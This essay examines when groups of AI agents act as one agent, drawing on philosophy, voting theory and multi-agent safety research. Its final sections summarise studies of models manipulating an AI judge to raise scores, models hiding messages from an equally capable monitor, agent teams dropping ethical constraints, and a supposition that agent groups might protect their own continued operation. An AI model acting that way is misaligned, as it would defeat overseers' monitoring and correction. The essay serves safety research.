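The most general objection is that a goal explains nothing if we can find one for any behavior. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and trying to maximize the chance that some event happens at least once. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, although it may be trivial, for instance if the event is certain to happen anyway.

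A natural response, accepting only interpretations on which the system's actual behavior is uniquely best, draws the wrong distinction. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with such an interpretation are exactly the deterministic ones, those whose inputs fully determine what they do. This rule would include a clock but exclude a program that sometimes chooses at random.

Jørgensen and colleagues' non-triviality condition doesn't fully solve the problem either. It excludes parts whose behavior never changes, but it allows a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Suppose a group changes its behavior at random whenever anything else changes. Under that utility function, each of these responses is rational, and the behavior varies, so the group passes. To fix this, one could also require that the goal rule out some of the things the group might have done.

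*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests for consistency instead of better predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent must act on incomplete information. The test is to specify a POMDP and check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about it and whether the system's actions are the best given those beliefs. This is stricter, but it requires access to the internal states, so a partner can't apply it to an opaque agent.

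Dennett's response to the lectern example still seems the best one. We should ask whether assuming a goal lets us predict something we couldn't have predicted as easily without it. For a group, we can test this by comparing the one-agent model with a model of the separate members, using interventions that weren't used to build either model. If both predict equally well, the one-agent model is still useful when it is much simpler, as it would be for a country of 412 voters.

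### The modeler chooses the mapping

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeler includes. Jørgensen and colleagues impose few general restrictions on the mapping because they think the right restrictions depend on the case. But a modeler with enough freedom in choosing the mapping can make almost any group look like an agent.

In the pollution model, suppose that after the tax, North and South each pollute 2 units instead of the predicted 2.25 and 1.25. The modeler can still make the formulas give 2 and 2 by setting A/B to 8 for both countries. But South's A/B was 6 before, and nobody has done anything to its citizens to change it. Once we fix the values of D/B, we can choose values of A/B that reproduce any pollution levels.

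This weakens the simulation's evidence about median voting. The network received the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences and could use them to set every country's A/B. It could have learned to predict pollution directly and then chosen whatever values of A/B gave that answer. Testing it on new interventions guards against memorizing the old ones but not against this shortcut. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes interventions have no effect. A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens and compare the result with a network that predicts pollution without treating countries as agents.

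There is some evidence that the mapping wasn't arbitrary. To estimate a country's D/B, Jørgensen and colleagues changed only the other countries' citizens and fitted a straight line to the country's response. The model would probably have done worse if the response had been very irregular. However, they don't report how well the line fitted for median voting, which would be better evidence of whether countries respond as agents than the overall error is.

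### Is it only the leader?

A group run by one leader may look like an agent only because the leader is one. If the same citizen always decides for North, a one-agent model with that citizen's goal fits perfectly. This also explains the random-dictator result. Each country acts exactly as a rational agent with its dictator's preferences would. The network failed because it had no information about which citizens had been chosen as dictators.

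The one-agent model can still be useful despite this objection. People who deal with a dictatorship can often predict its behavior well by treating it as a single agent, but that doesn't show that a new goal has formed at the group level.

Changing the preferences of leader and followers separately shows how much a group's goal depends on its leader. Under VCG, lowering any citizen's taste for pollution lowers the country's too, whereas under a permanent dictator only the dictator's taste matters. For AI teams, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) uses a related design, running each scenario in two versions to measure how senior agents use the material their subordinates give them. If a lead agent ignores this material, the team is just an extension of that agent. But even a lead agent that relies on it may be the only source of the team's goal, since subordinates can supply facts without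 influencing the goal.

### What a test on language models might look like

Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test their framework on groups of language models. They discuss some possible uses, such as checking whether two models meant to oppose each other in a debate are really working together. No later study seems to have run such a test.

The closest method so far deals with individual agents. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language-model agents from their behavior in three strategic games and 15 other tests. It allows for mistakes, because a researcher who assumes perfect choices may mistake a reasoning error for a preference. The same problem would arise with groups, perhaps more often, since groups can also make coordination mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions allow for approximate rationality,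 but their models describe groups that have settled into stable behavior, not agents that are still learning or that keep cycling through the same behaviors.

Riedl's guessing game, in which ten agents' numbers must add up to a hidden target, would be a good first test of when it helps to treat a group as one agent. A single agent that chose the total and halved the remaining range each time would soon find any target. Ten agents that each halve their own range can miss the same target forever, so treating them as one agent leads to a wrong prediction. Groups that find the target are better candidates for being treated as one agent. The next step would be to change the target during the game, tell the agents that it has changed, and see whether their total moves to the new target.

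Lee's market would allow a similar test. The four Claude sellers charged nearly as much as a single owner of all four firms would. If someone raised production costs partway through, a single owner would raise prices by a predictable amount. Sellers that had largely stopped reacting would probably keep their prices the same, which would be evidence that the high prices came from habit rather than a joint goal.

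### The four cases

**A model that calls a search service (a)** is best described as one agent and a tool. If the service started listing the oldest pages first, the model might reword its queries to get recent ones. But if the service's results began to mislead the model, the service would keep returning them until its operators stepped in, much like the thermostat and its designers. Treating the pair as one agent that wants to answer the user's question would predict its behavior quite well, but no better than treating the model and its surrounding software as the agent and the service as part of its environment.

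**A lead agent and its sub-agents (b)** are the most promising case. Suppose the company tells the lead agent that the program must now use less memory, even if it runs more slowly. If the sub-agents' combined work shifts accordingly, and others take over when one stops working, then treating the group as one agent lets us predict something that would be hard to predict from each sub-agent separately. The one-agent model fails when coordination breaks down. For example, Carlini's agents, which had no leader, overwrote each other's fixes, which a single agent with the goal of finishing the compiler would not have done.

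A team's apparent goal may also differ from what its owner asked for. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed their behavior specifications less well. The transcripts suggest that sub-agents worked on narrow parts of the problem and dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole. This could make a team appear to care more about business than its members do. One could test this explanation by giving every sub-agent the full constraints. If the constraints had only been lost, the team's behavior should improve, whereas a team pursuing business success above all else would presumably look for a way around them.

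**Two companies' agents that negotiate (c)** can look like one agent in some respects but not others. Suppose Monday delivery costs the supplier $100 and is worth $300 to the manufacturer, while Friday delivery costs $50 and is worth $100. Monday leaves $200 to share and Friday only $50, so two competent negotiators will probably agree on Monday and argue about the price. If overtime pay then raises the cost of Monday delivery to $280, Monday leaves only $20 to share, and they will probably switch to Friday. A single owner of both companies would make the same choices. The one-agent model predicts the delivery date well but not the price, on which the two agents' goals conflict. Neither company could run the whole test alone, because each can change only its own agent's instructions.

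**The agents on Moltbook (d)** seem to have no common goal that would help predict what they do. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that their joint answers to problems were correct far less often than a single model's, and that most comments were superficial or irrelevant. A group that performs poorly may still have a goal, but a goal it hardly ever serves is of little use for prediction. The theorem about members that never respond can't settle whether these agents share a goal, because Feng and colleagues found that they respond strongly to social rewards. The clearest adaptation on the site comes from its operator, who can rewrite the checklist when the agents' behavior is unsatisfactory. Posts fell sharply after one such change, but any goal behind the change was the operator's.

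## Is acting like one agent enough to be one?

Dennett considers a system an agent if we can usefully predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accepts successful prediction as good evidence of agency but defines agency by three things the system must have: beliefs (states that represent how things are), goals (states that represent how it would like things to be), and a capacity to act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen. A team of programming agents would need something that works as the team's own beliefs, such as a file listing which tests pass that every member checks before choosing a task.

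Prediction alone is a low standard for agency. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls these models "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that we can interpret their behavior as if they had beliefs, whatever happens inside them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as calling such states "cheap", because a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has them too. Congdon objects that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether the beliefs are real. Groups acquire quasi-beliefs just as easily, because we can interpret their behavior in the same way.

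### Three reviewers and one release

Suppose a team releases code only if it is both correct and secure, and three reviewers vote.

| | Correct? | Secure? | Correct and secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are that the code is correct, that it is secure, and that it isn't both. Someone who heard only the first two answers would expect the team to release the code, while someone who heard only the third would not.

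The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found this problem in courts with several judges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. In their example, a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Two of the three judges accept each condition, but only one accepts both. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the problem the "doctrinal paradox" or "discursive dilemma".

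*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averages and medians of numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. Suppose three agents estimate how many requests a server gets per second and how many megabytes each request uses. The first estimates 10 requests of 3 megabytes each, the second 20 requests of 1 megabyte, and the third 30 requests of 2 megabytes, so their totals are 30, 20 and 60 megabytes per second. The median and average estimates are both 20 requests and 2 megabytes, which would give a total of 40, but the median total is 30 and the average total is about 37.

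### What a repair costs

The team can vote on correctness and security separately and derive the answer about release from the results. Under this premise-based procedure, the team releases the code even though two of the three reviewers think it fails a requirement. Now suppose the code must also be fast, and each reviewer finds a different fault. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the team releases the code in the belief that it is ready, a belief that no reviewer holds.

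Under a conclusion-based procedure, the reviewers vote only on whether to release the code, and they hold it back. But the group can't tell the programmer what to fix, because there is no particular fault that a majority believes the code has.

The two procedures also have different error rates. Suppose each reviewer judges each property correctly 80% of the time, and all the errors are independent. If the code is correct and secure, the premise-based procedure releases it about 80% of the time and the conclusion-based one about 70%. If the code is correct but insecure, the premise-based procedure releases it about 9% of the time and the conclusion-based one about 7%. A team that fears a security breach more than a delay might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion. The premise-based procedure also gives reviewers a reason to misreport their judgments. Reviewer B, who wants to stop the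 release, can stop it by falsely calling the code incorrect.

No cleverer rule avoids all such costs. List and Pettit proved the first theorem to this effect in 2002, and a later version by Dietrich and List, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has four conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- The group reaches a view on every question, and its views are consistent.
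- The group's view on a question depends only on the members' views on that same question.
- If all the members agree on a question, the group agrees with them.

When the questions are linked as they are here, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, which adopt the views of one fixed member whatever the others think. A group without a dictator therefore has to give up one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure does not meet the third, because the team's view on release depends on votes about other questions. A group can also leave some questions open, or rely on its members' views lining up along a single scale.

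Another option is to settle questions in a fixed order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. This keeps the group consistent over time, but the result depends on the order. If the reviewers vote on release first and correctness second, the team rejects the release, accepts that the code is correct, and then has to call it insecure, although two of the three think it is secure. Whoever sets the order can influence what the group believes. The group also needs a record of its earlier decisions, and language-model agents can follow that record only if it is in their context.

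### Which groups have views of their own?

Test case (b), the company's lead agent and sub-agents, comes closest to being one agent. If the agents decide by a fixed procedure, write each decision into the shared folder and act on it later, the team has beliefs it can keep consistent. Its goal can be stored in the same folder. If the lead agent decides everything alone, the team's beliefs are the lead agent's.

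The purchasing and sales agents in test case (c) can sign an order that commits both companies, but they have no procedure for forming a joint view on questions such as what the goods are worth. In test case (a), the search service stores information but has no goals to combine with the model's. Moltbook, test case (d), is less clear. *Collective Wisdom* requires a group agent to have an organizational structure for forming judgments, such as a voting procedure, which a crowd of pedestrians lacks. Moltbook has upvotes, but they only rank posts. No agent has to act on the top-ranked post or keep later posts consistent with it.

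Even test case (b) is less certain when the group consists of copies of one model. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority view after a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The discussions also lost facts, and the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the information. Such a group may reach a consistent view, but that view comes largely from the model, and the discussion may only lose evidence.

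*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's theory to fully automated corporations, which might have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their member agents. It suggests that if AI systems work better when they specialize, they will need to coordinate, and group agency may easily emerge from this coordination. But coordination alone doesn't seem to be enough. List points out that workers on strike, and villagers who provide a public good together, coordinate without forming a group agent. A corporation's agents would also need a way to form and keep joint views, and someone may have to design it.

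### Plans that fit together

People can intend to do something together without any group having beliefs of its own. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work Jørgensen and colleagues count among the foundations of the subject, analyzes this as shared intention. Suppose two people paint a house together. On Bratman's account:

- each intends that they paint the house together
- each intends that this happen through the other's intention as well as their own, with plans that fit together
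- all this is common knowledge between them.

If one person plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue, their plans don't fit together. But they can have different reasons for painting it. One may want to sell the house, and the other may just like painting. The second condition excludes force and trickery. An agent that gets another to act by hiding an instruction in a message doesn't share an intention with it, even if the result looks like teamwork.

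The sub-agents in test case (b) can meet these conditions if each knows the team's purpose. In Carlini's compiler project, agents claimed tasks by writing files that the others could read, which helped their plans fit together. A sub-agent that is asked only to look up a recipe, and is told nothing about the meal, can't intend that the team cook the meal.

Bratman's account describes test case (c) most clearly. The purchasing agent and the sales agent may share an intention to agree on an order, as two chess players share an intention to play a game that each wants to win. They don't share an intention about the price. Since neither can see the other's plans, each has to infer from messages and past conduct whether their plans fit together. Halpern and Moses showed that common knowledge can't be achieved over an unreliable connection, so Bratman's common-knowledge condition also has to be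 relaxed to something like well-founded mutual expectation.

The search service in test case (a) has no plans that could fit with the model's. Few agents on Moltbook return to their own threads, and only those that keep up a joint project could qualify.

Bratman treats shared intention as a relation between agents, and he doesn't need a group agent to explain it. List holds that joint action based on shared intention may help a group agent function but isn't enough to create one.

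### Otto's notebook and the search service

Test case (a) raises a different possibility, that the search service becomes part of the model's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar idea about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Their three main conditions are that Otto has the notebook reliably at hand, can use it easily, and automatically trusts what it says.

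An API call to a search service meets these conditions only partly. The service can fail, limit the number of requests or shut out a customer, so access is less reliable than Otto's access to his notebook. It is easy to use, since the model only has to write a query. But the model should not trust the results automatically, because they include pages anyone could have written. A careful model compares them, as a careful reader compares newspaper reports.

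The conversation record meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions much better. The surrounding software supplies it with every call, and the model can use it without a query and generally treats the earlier replies as its own, even if a programmer wrote them. A notes file that the software always loads into the context meets the conditions almost as well. By these conditions, there is a strong case for counting the record as part of the agent, but only a weak one for counting a service the agent occasionally searches.

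The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa developed the standard objection, which is that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. A mathematician may depend on a pencil to solve a problem, but that doesn't make the pencil part of the mathematician's mind. Defenders answer that their argument rests on what Otto's notebook does, not merely on how closely he is connected to it. They say we would call it memory if something in his head played the same role, and they see no reason why its location should matter. Critics reply that a notebook works very differently from human memory.

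The objection is harder to apply to language-model agents. Adams and Aizawa can contrast the notebook with memory inside the brain, but a language model behind a stateless API has no inner memory of the conversation to contrast with the stored record.

Even if the extended-mind argument succeeds, it shows only that one agent is larger, not that two agents are one. A folder that two sub-agents rely on could be part of both, like a couple's shared diary. The negotiators in test case (c) have opposing interests and shouldn't automatically trust each other's messages. Moltbook's agents don't choose what others post, and few seem to rely on any particular partner.

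### Is "the group decided" only shorthand?

An individualist can accept that groups do useful things and still deny that they are agents. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a claim about what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist. She contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who studies experimentally how individuals align their intentions.

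In reply to the shorthand view, List argues that if we can't explain a group's behavior without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations treat states the same way, as in studies of the Cold War. The argument doesn't apply to a random collection of pedestrians, because calling them an agent explains nothing. It still applies to a group whose members disagree, as long as explaining the group's overall behavior requires treating it as an agent.

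The reviewers provide a second answer. When each has found a different fault, "the team believes the code is ready" can't be shorthand for what the members believe, since none of them believes it is ready. The individualist can reply that it is shorthand for the members' votes on each requirement and the rule for combining them. List agrees that facts about the members determine what the group believes, but he denies that the group's view on a question therefore reduces to the members' views on that question. Both positions seem defensible, since they agree about what happened and differ over whether the group's belief is an additional fact or a summary of facts about the members.

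List also describes group agents as a special kind of AI that runs on people and their procedures instead of on electronics. He notes that people make up a firm, so their attitudes help to constitute the firm's, whereas they only build and operate an ordinary AI system. People also design a team of AI agents, but the member agents make up the team as staff make up a firm. The theorem about voting rules therefore applies to the team's members just as it applies to human reviewers.

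Individualists, who explain a group's behavior through its members, have an advantage with AI teams. An investigator with the logs and the models can often replay much of what each agent did, whereas nobody can rerun a board meeting with the same directors in the same state of mind. This makes it less clear that we need to treat the team as an agent, though doing so may still give the better explanation. For example, replaying 10,000 agents may reproduce a result without showing which differences between them mattered.

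### What counts as one AI system?

All these accounts assume that we already know who the members are. With people this is rarely a problem. With language models, there are at least four candidates for what a user is talking to, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, take from Chalmers:

- **The model:** the function that the weights define, which is the same in millions of conversations.
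- **The physical instance:** the hardware running the model. One conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, while one chip handles many conversations at once.
- **The virtual instance:** the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **The thread:** a chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the model changes.

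Chalmers favors the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which the shopper sees as a single cart even though machines around the world implement it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner we seem to have in a conversation with a language model is an illusion. The model produces each token in a separate pass through its weights, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next. This is a much weaker connection than the memories and desires that link a person's present to their past. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the key-value cache, through which each pass can draw on the internal results of all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 such connections feeding into the prediction at the 101st token.

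Some of these connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude started the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation handed from one model to another contains two successive minds, whereas on Chalmers's thread view there would be only one.

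Beckmann and Butlin's argument is a stronger reply to Birch when a conversation stays on one server than when it changes servers. Providers usually don't move the cache to the new server, which instead rebuilds it from the transcript. If the model is the same, the rebuilt cache is nearly identical to the old one, and Beckmann and Butlin think that may be enough continuity. But at the moment of the switch, only the transcript and the identical weights connect the two servers, as Birch says.

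Congdon raises a different problem for threads. Congdon hasn't tried it, but expects that two models taking turns producing single tokens would still write coherent text. If so, we can't conclude from a text's coherence that one continuing system wrote it.

Another option is to count agents by character. A company may present one named assistant whose replies come from several models. Kulveit (2025) suggests in *The Pando Problem* that developers could recreate an AI character fairly faithfully by training a different model on enough examples of it. Some evidence indicates that models represent characters in similar ways. Beckmann and Butlin report a study in which three open-weight models played 275 roles, from librarian to demon. The main dimension separating the roles ran from the helpful assistant to more fantastical characters, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 across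 the models. This shows that the models organize characters similarly, but not that the same individual appears in all three. Beckmann and Butlin tie each character to a particular model or conversation, so on their views the company's assistant would still be several minds.

### Copies that vote, split and merge

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Someone can cut down one tree and leave the others standing, so each tree is an individual in one sense, but in another the whole grove is one organism. Kulveit uses Pando to argue that "how many AIs are there?" may also have no single answer, because what we should count depends on what we want to know.

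*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes ways of training two AIs that make them the same in some senses but not others. Developers could have Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation and reward them as a single player, so that two different models share a context and a reward. They could also have two copies of GPT solve different parts of a mathematics problem and reward both for the combined answer, so that the copies share a model and a reward but have different contexts.

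This difficulty has practical consequences when agents vote. Two of the three reviewers found the code secure. If Reviewer B, which found it insecure, makes two copies of itself with the same context, a three-to-two majority now finds it insecure. The group has changed its belief without new evidence. A group of AI agents that decides by majority therefore needs a rule for what counts as a separate voter. Having separate accounts or contexts may not be enough if the copies all repeat one judgment.

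*How to Count AIs* emphasizes that agents can also split and merge, and notes that a "single" agent is often already a combination of instances of several models. Suppose, as routinely happens, the software sends one sub-agent's transcript to two new instances, one to write tests and the other to write documentation. On the thread view, each instance continues the same history, but they now differ from each other, so they can't both be the original agent. If a lead agent later combines their transcripts, the resulting instance continues two histories. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases for people and argued that psychological continuity, which can branch, matters more than strict identity.

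A group agent may therefore be easier to track over time than its members. Carlini's 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, while the shared code, tests and notes lasted throughout. A human organization also survives changes of staff, although its staff are much easier to count than the AI members of a group.

How one counts changes what the test cases contain:

- **(a)** The model and the search service might be one thread and one tool, but if the provider switches models during the conversation, Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds and a tool.
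- **(b)** A lead agent and sub-agents that run on one model are one system if we count models and many if we count threads. Counting threads helps to explain why one sub-agent can be ignorant of what another knows.
- **(c)** The purchasing and sales agents could run on the same model without either company knowing. They would still have different information and opposing instructions, so counting them as one would hide the most important facts about the negotiation.
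- **(d)** Moltbook presumably has far fewer models than accounts.

Kulveit warns that human ideas of individuality can lead us to expect more stable goals from one conversation than it has, and to overlook coordination between copies that never communicate. If two copies can predict that they will reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to have a sword fight between them. A real fight is hard, because the person controlling both hands knows what each will do, but a staged one is easy. The comparison fits copies with the same context better than copies with private information, such as the two negotiators.

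### Agents made of agents

If a group and its members can all be agents at once, it may be a mistake to count only the group or only the members. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an earlier essay written as a dialogue with Claude, observes that corporations contain departments, which contain people, and that it can be useful to treat every level as an agent. Kulveit argues that we lack mathematics for this. A good theory would describe a group and its members as the same type of object, each with something like beliefs and goals. It would also cover conflicts between levels, including cases where a group gains agency and its members lose it as a result.

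Voting theory doesn't qualify, because it takes a set of agents and produces a decision, not another agent. Kulveit thinks Cartesian Frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, comes closer but represents actions better than goals. The later framework by Jørgensen and colleagues meets part of the demand, since it gives members and groups the same kind of utility function. But it replaces the model of the members with a model of the group, so it is less suited to describing conflict between them, such as a sub-agent resisting its team's decision.

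A reviewer of Kulveit's essay proposed a model of group intention in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Tossing may be the single best option for each agent, for example if it believes the other will exploit any fixed choice. But tossing both coins could never be the single best option for someone choosing for the pair, because the expected result is an average of the four possible outcomes and can't be better than the best of them. So each agent shows intent, but the pair doesn't. If both agents choose heads instead, the pair shows intent too.

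The reviewer calls this model extremely simplistic, and like the "uniquely best" rule that McGregor and colleagues examined, it can fail to attribute intent to groups that act partly at random. But it fits one feature of test case (c), where a purchasing agent might vary its offers unpredictably to hide its limit from the sales agent. That makes sense for a negotiator facing an opponent, but a single owner of both companies would gain nothing from it.

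## What changes for safety testing and responsibility if the group counts as one agent?

A company that treats each sub-agent as a separate agent will probably test each one and release the team if they all pass. If it treats the team as one agent, it has to test the team as well. The difference matters whenever a group can cause harm even though each member behaves well alone.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a professor who wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The professor wants an answer only if the host's agent can look it up, but the host's agent asks the visitor and explains who wants to know. Both agents were being helpful, and a test of either one alone would probably have found no fault. The agent languages of the 1990s had different message types for asking an agent to look something up and asking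 it to find out from others, but an ordinary English sentence can leave it unclear which one the sender means.

### Faults that appear only in combination

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can do harm by combining models that are each safe on their own.

Harm can also arise when nobody intends it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for letting an emergency vehicle pass, which is to pull over to the right, and another on the Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers trained the models to disagree, so the figures don't measure how often such clashes would happen in practice.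 But each copy might well have passed a test on its own country's rules, so testing them separately could have missed the problem.

In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the judge in 4% of cases when the prompt named another language model as the judge, but never when it named a human. A safety test that named only human judges would have missed the problem.

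Groups might also acquire goals that their members lack. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents that depend on one another to finish a task might, as a group, start to protect their own continued operation. They call such possibilities somewhat speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no group of advanced agents whose collective agency posed an obvious risk. The teams that Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026 showed a milder problem. They neglected some of their ethical constraints, but perhaps only because the instructions got lost.

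### Too little cooperation, or too much

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to act together. | Two cars pull over to opposite sides. |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. | Fishing agents empty a shared lake. |
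| Collusion | Agents cooperate where others need them to compete. | Sellers keep prices high. |

In one experiment, groups of agents shared the fish in a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent this kind of failure. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This would please the user, but if many people had such assistants, the restaurants would fill up with reservations that nobody meant to keep.

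A test for collective agency can't also serve as a safety test, because a group can be unsafe when it acts too little like one agent, as when sub-agents miscoordinate, or too much like one, as when sellers collude. The companies in test case (c) want their agents to act only partly like one agent, cooperating on the delivery date and competing on the price.

Collusion is a particular problem for safety methods in which one model checks another. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to pass a hidden message to another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the study is evidence that models can collude, but it doesn't show whether they tend to. Both models are old, and newer ones may succeed more often, since GPT-4 did better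 than the less capable GPT-3.5.

### What a test covers

A tester can examine a model on its own, a model with its tools and instructions, or a whole group of agents. Each step adds ways to do harm. A model with tools can delete files, and several agents with access to the same files can also undo each other's work, as Carlini's 16 agents did.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were testing AI systems in isolation. The researchers knew of no security tests of the leading models that covered more than individual systems. Dignum and Dignum found no agreed methods or benchmarks for judging the performance, safety or autonomy of agentic systems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for governing economies of AI agents, still describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

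Groups of agents are hard to test partly because there are so many possible groups. Twenty agents can form 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. Experiments with many copies of a model are also expensive, and realistic enough test environments are hard to build. Agents from different developers will interact after release, so the developers may need to test them together beforehand, which means sharing commercially sensitive information with a competitor. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange such tests.

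The four test cases differ in how practical this is:

- **(a)** A developer can test the model together with the search service, and include misleading pages in the results.
- **(b)** The company can run exactly the team it plans to use. It should repeat the test if it changes the lead agent or what the sub-agents share, even if every sub-agent stays the same.
- **(c)** Each company can test its own agent against a range of stand-ins for the other, some of them hostile. It can't test the real pair without the other company's help.
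- **(d)** Moltbook has no fixed group to test. Its operator could try out a new checklist on a small share of the agents before sending it to all of them.

### General ability from many narrow parts

Group tests become more important if a group can be generally capable even though none of its members is. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how this might happen. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each AI service as a tile that covers part of it, such as translation or route planning. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services builds a new one to fill it. Drexler argues that a system that could keep extending itself this way would amount to general artificial intelligence, even if no single part could do everything.

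Drexler doesn't think such a system would have to be a single agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, and some services may be designed to oppose each other, as when one proposes a plan and another criticizes it. A customer can also switch from one service to its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent. This last argument seems weaker than the others, because people can also play two departments of one company off against each other.

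Drexler also argues that designers can prevent collusion, because a service that works as a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt to another service's purposes. That is true of a translation program that handles each sentence separately, but less true of a language-model agent, whose behavior can change with every message added to its context. Drexler does warn that linked services might develop risky, agent-like behavior that nobody intended.

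Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply a similar idea to present-day agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. They define an AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. In their example, a lead agent has to write a financial report. It has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures, and a third write code to analyze the trends, and then it combines the results.

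They expect the patchwork to grow mainly for economic reasons. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so customers will often prefer cheaper specialists, and standards such as MCP and A2A make specialists easier to combine. Progress could be gradual, or it could be sudden if someone introduces a lead agent that is much better at dividing up work. The group's abilities would then jump even though none of the specialists had changed, so retesting the specialists individually would not detect the jump.

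The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tested agents on financial analysis, teamwork greatly improved an ability that single agents already had, but it didn't create a new one. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that single agents are too limited for long jobs, citing a figure of under three hours for most models on software tasks. That figure is out of date, because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has since measured times well above three hours for the best models. As single agents become more capable, there is less need for a patchwork of them, although the argument about cost still applies.

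Tomašev and colleagues suggest some signs of a patchwork AGI. A network of agents would routinely solve tasks in many fields that no member could solve alone. Some members might also form a stable, closely connected core. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem don't clearly qualify, because they worked in a single field and OpenAI reported no attempt by one agent with the same resources.

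### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for such networks. In the outermost technical layer, agents would trade in a controlled market, with gates on incoming data and outgoing actions. The market could charge agents for harming others. For instance, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with entries that are 95% redundant, because this makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Agents would put up a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.

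Each agent would also have to meet minimum safety standards before entering the market. For example, its overseers would have to be able to stop the agent and any work it had handed to other agents. People and software would monitor the market for sudden jumps in ability or groups gathering too many resources. Laws, insurance and international agreements would provide protection from outside the market.

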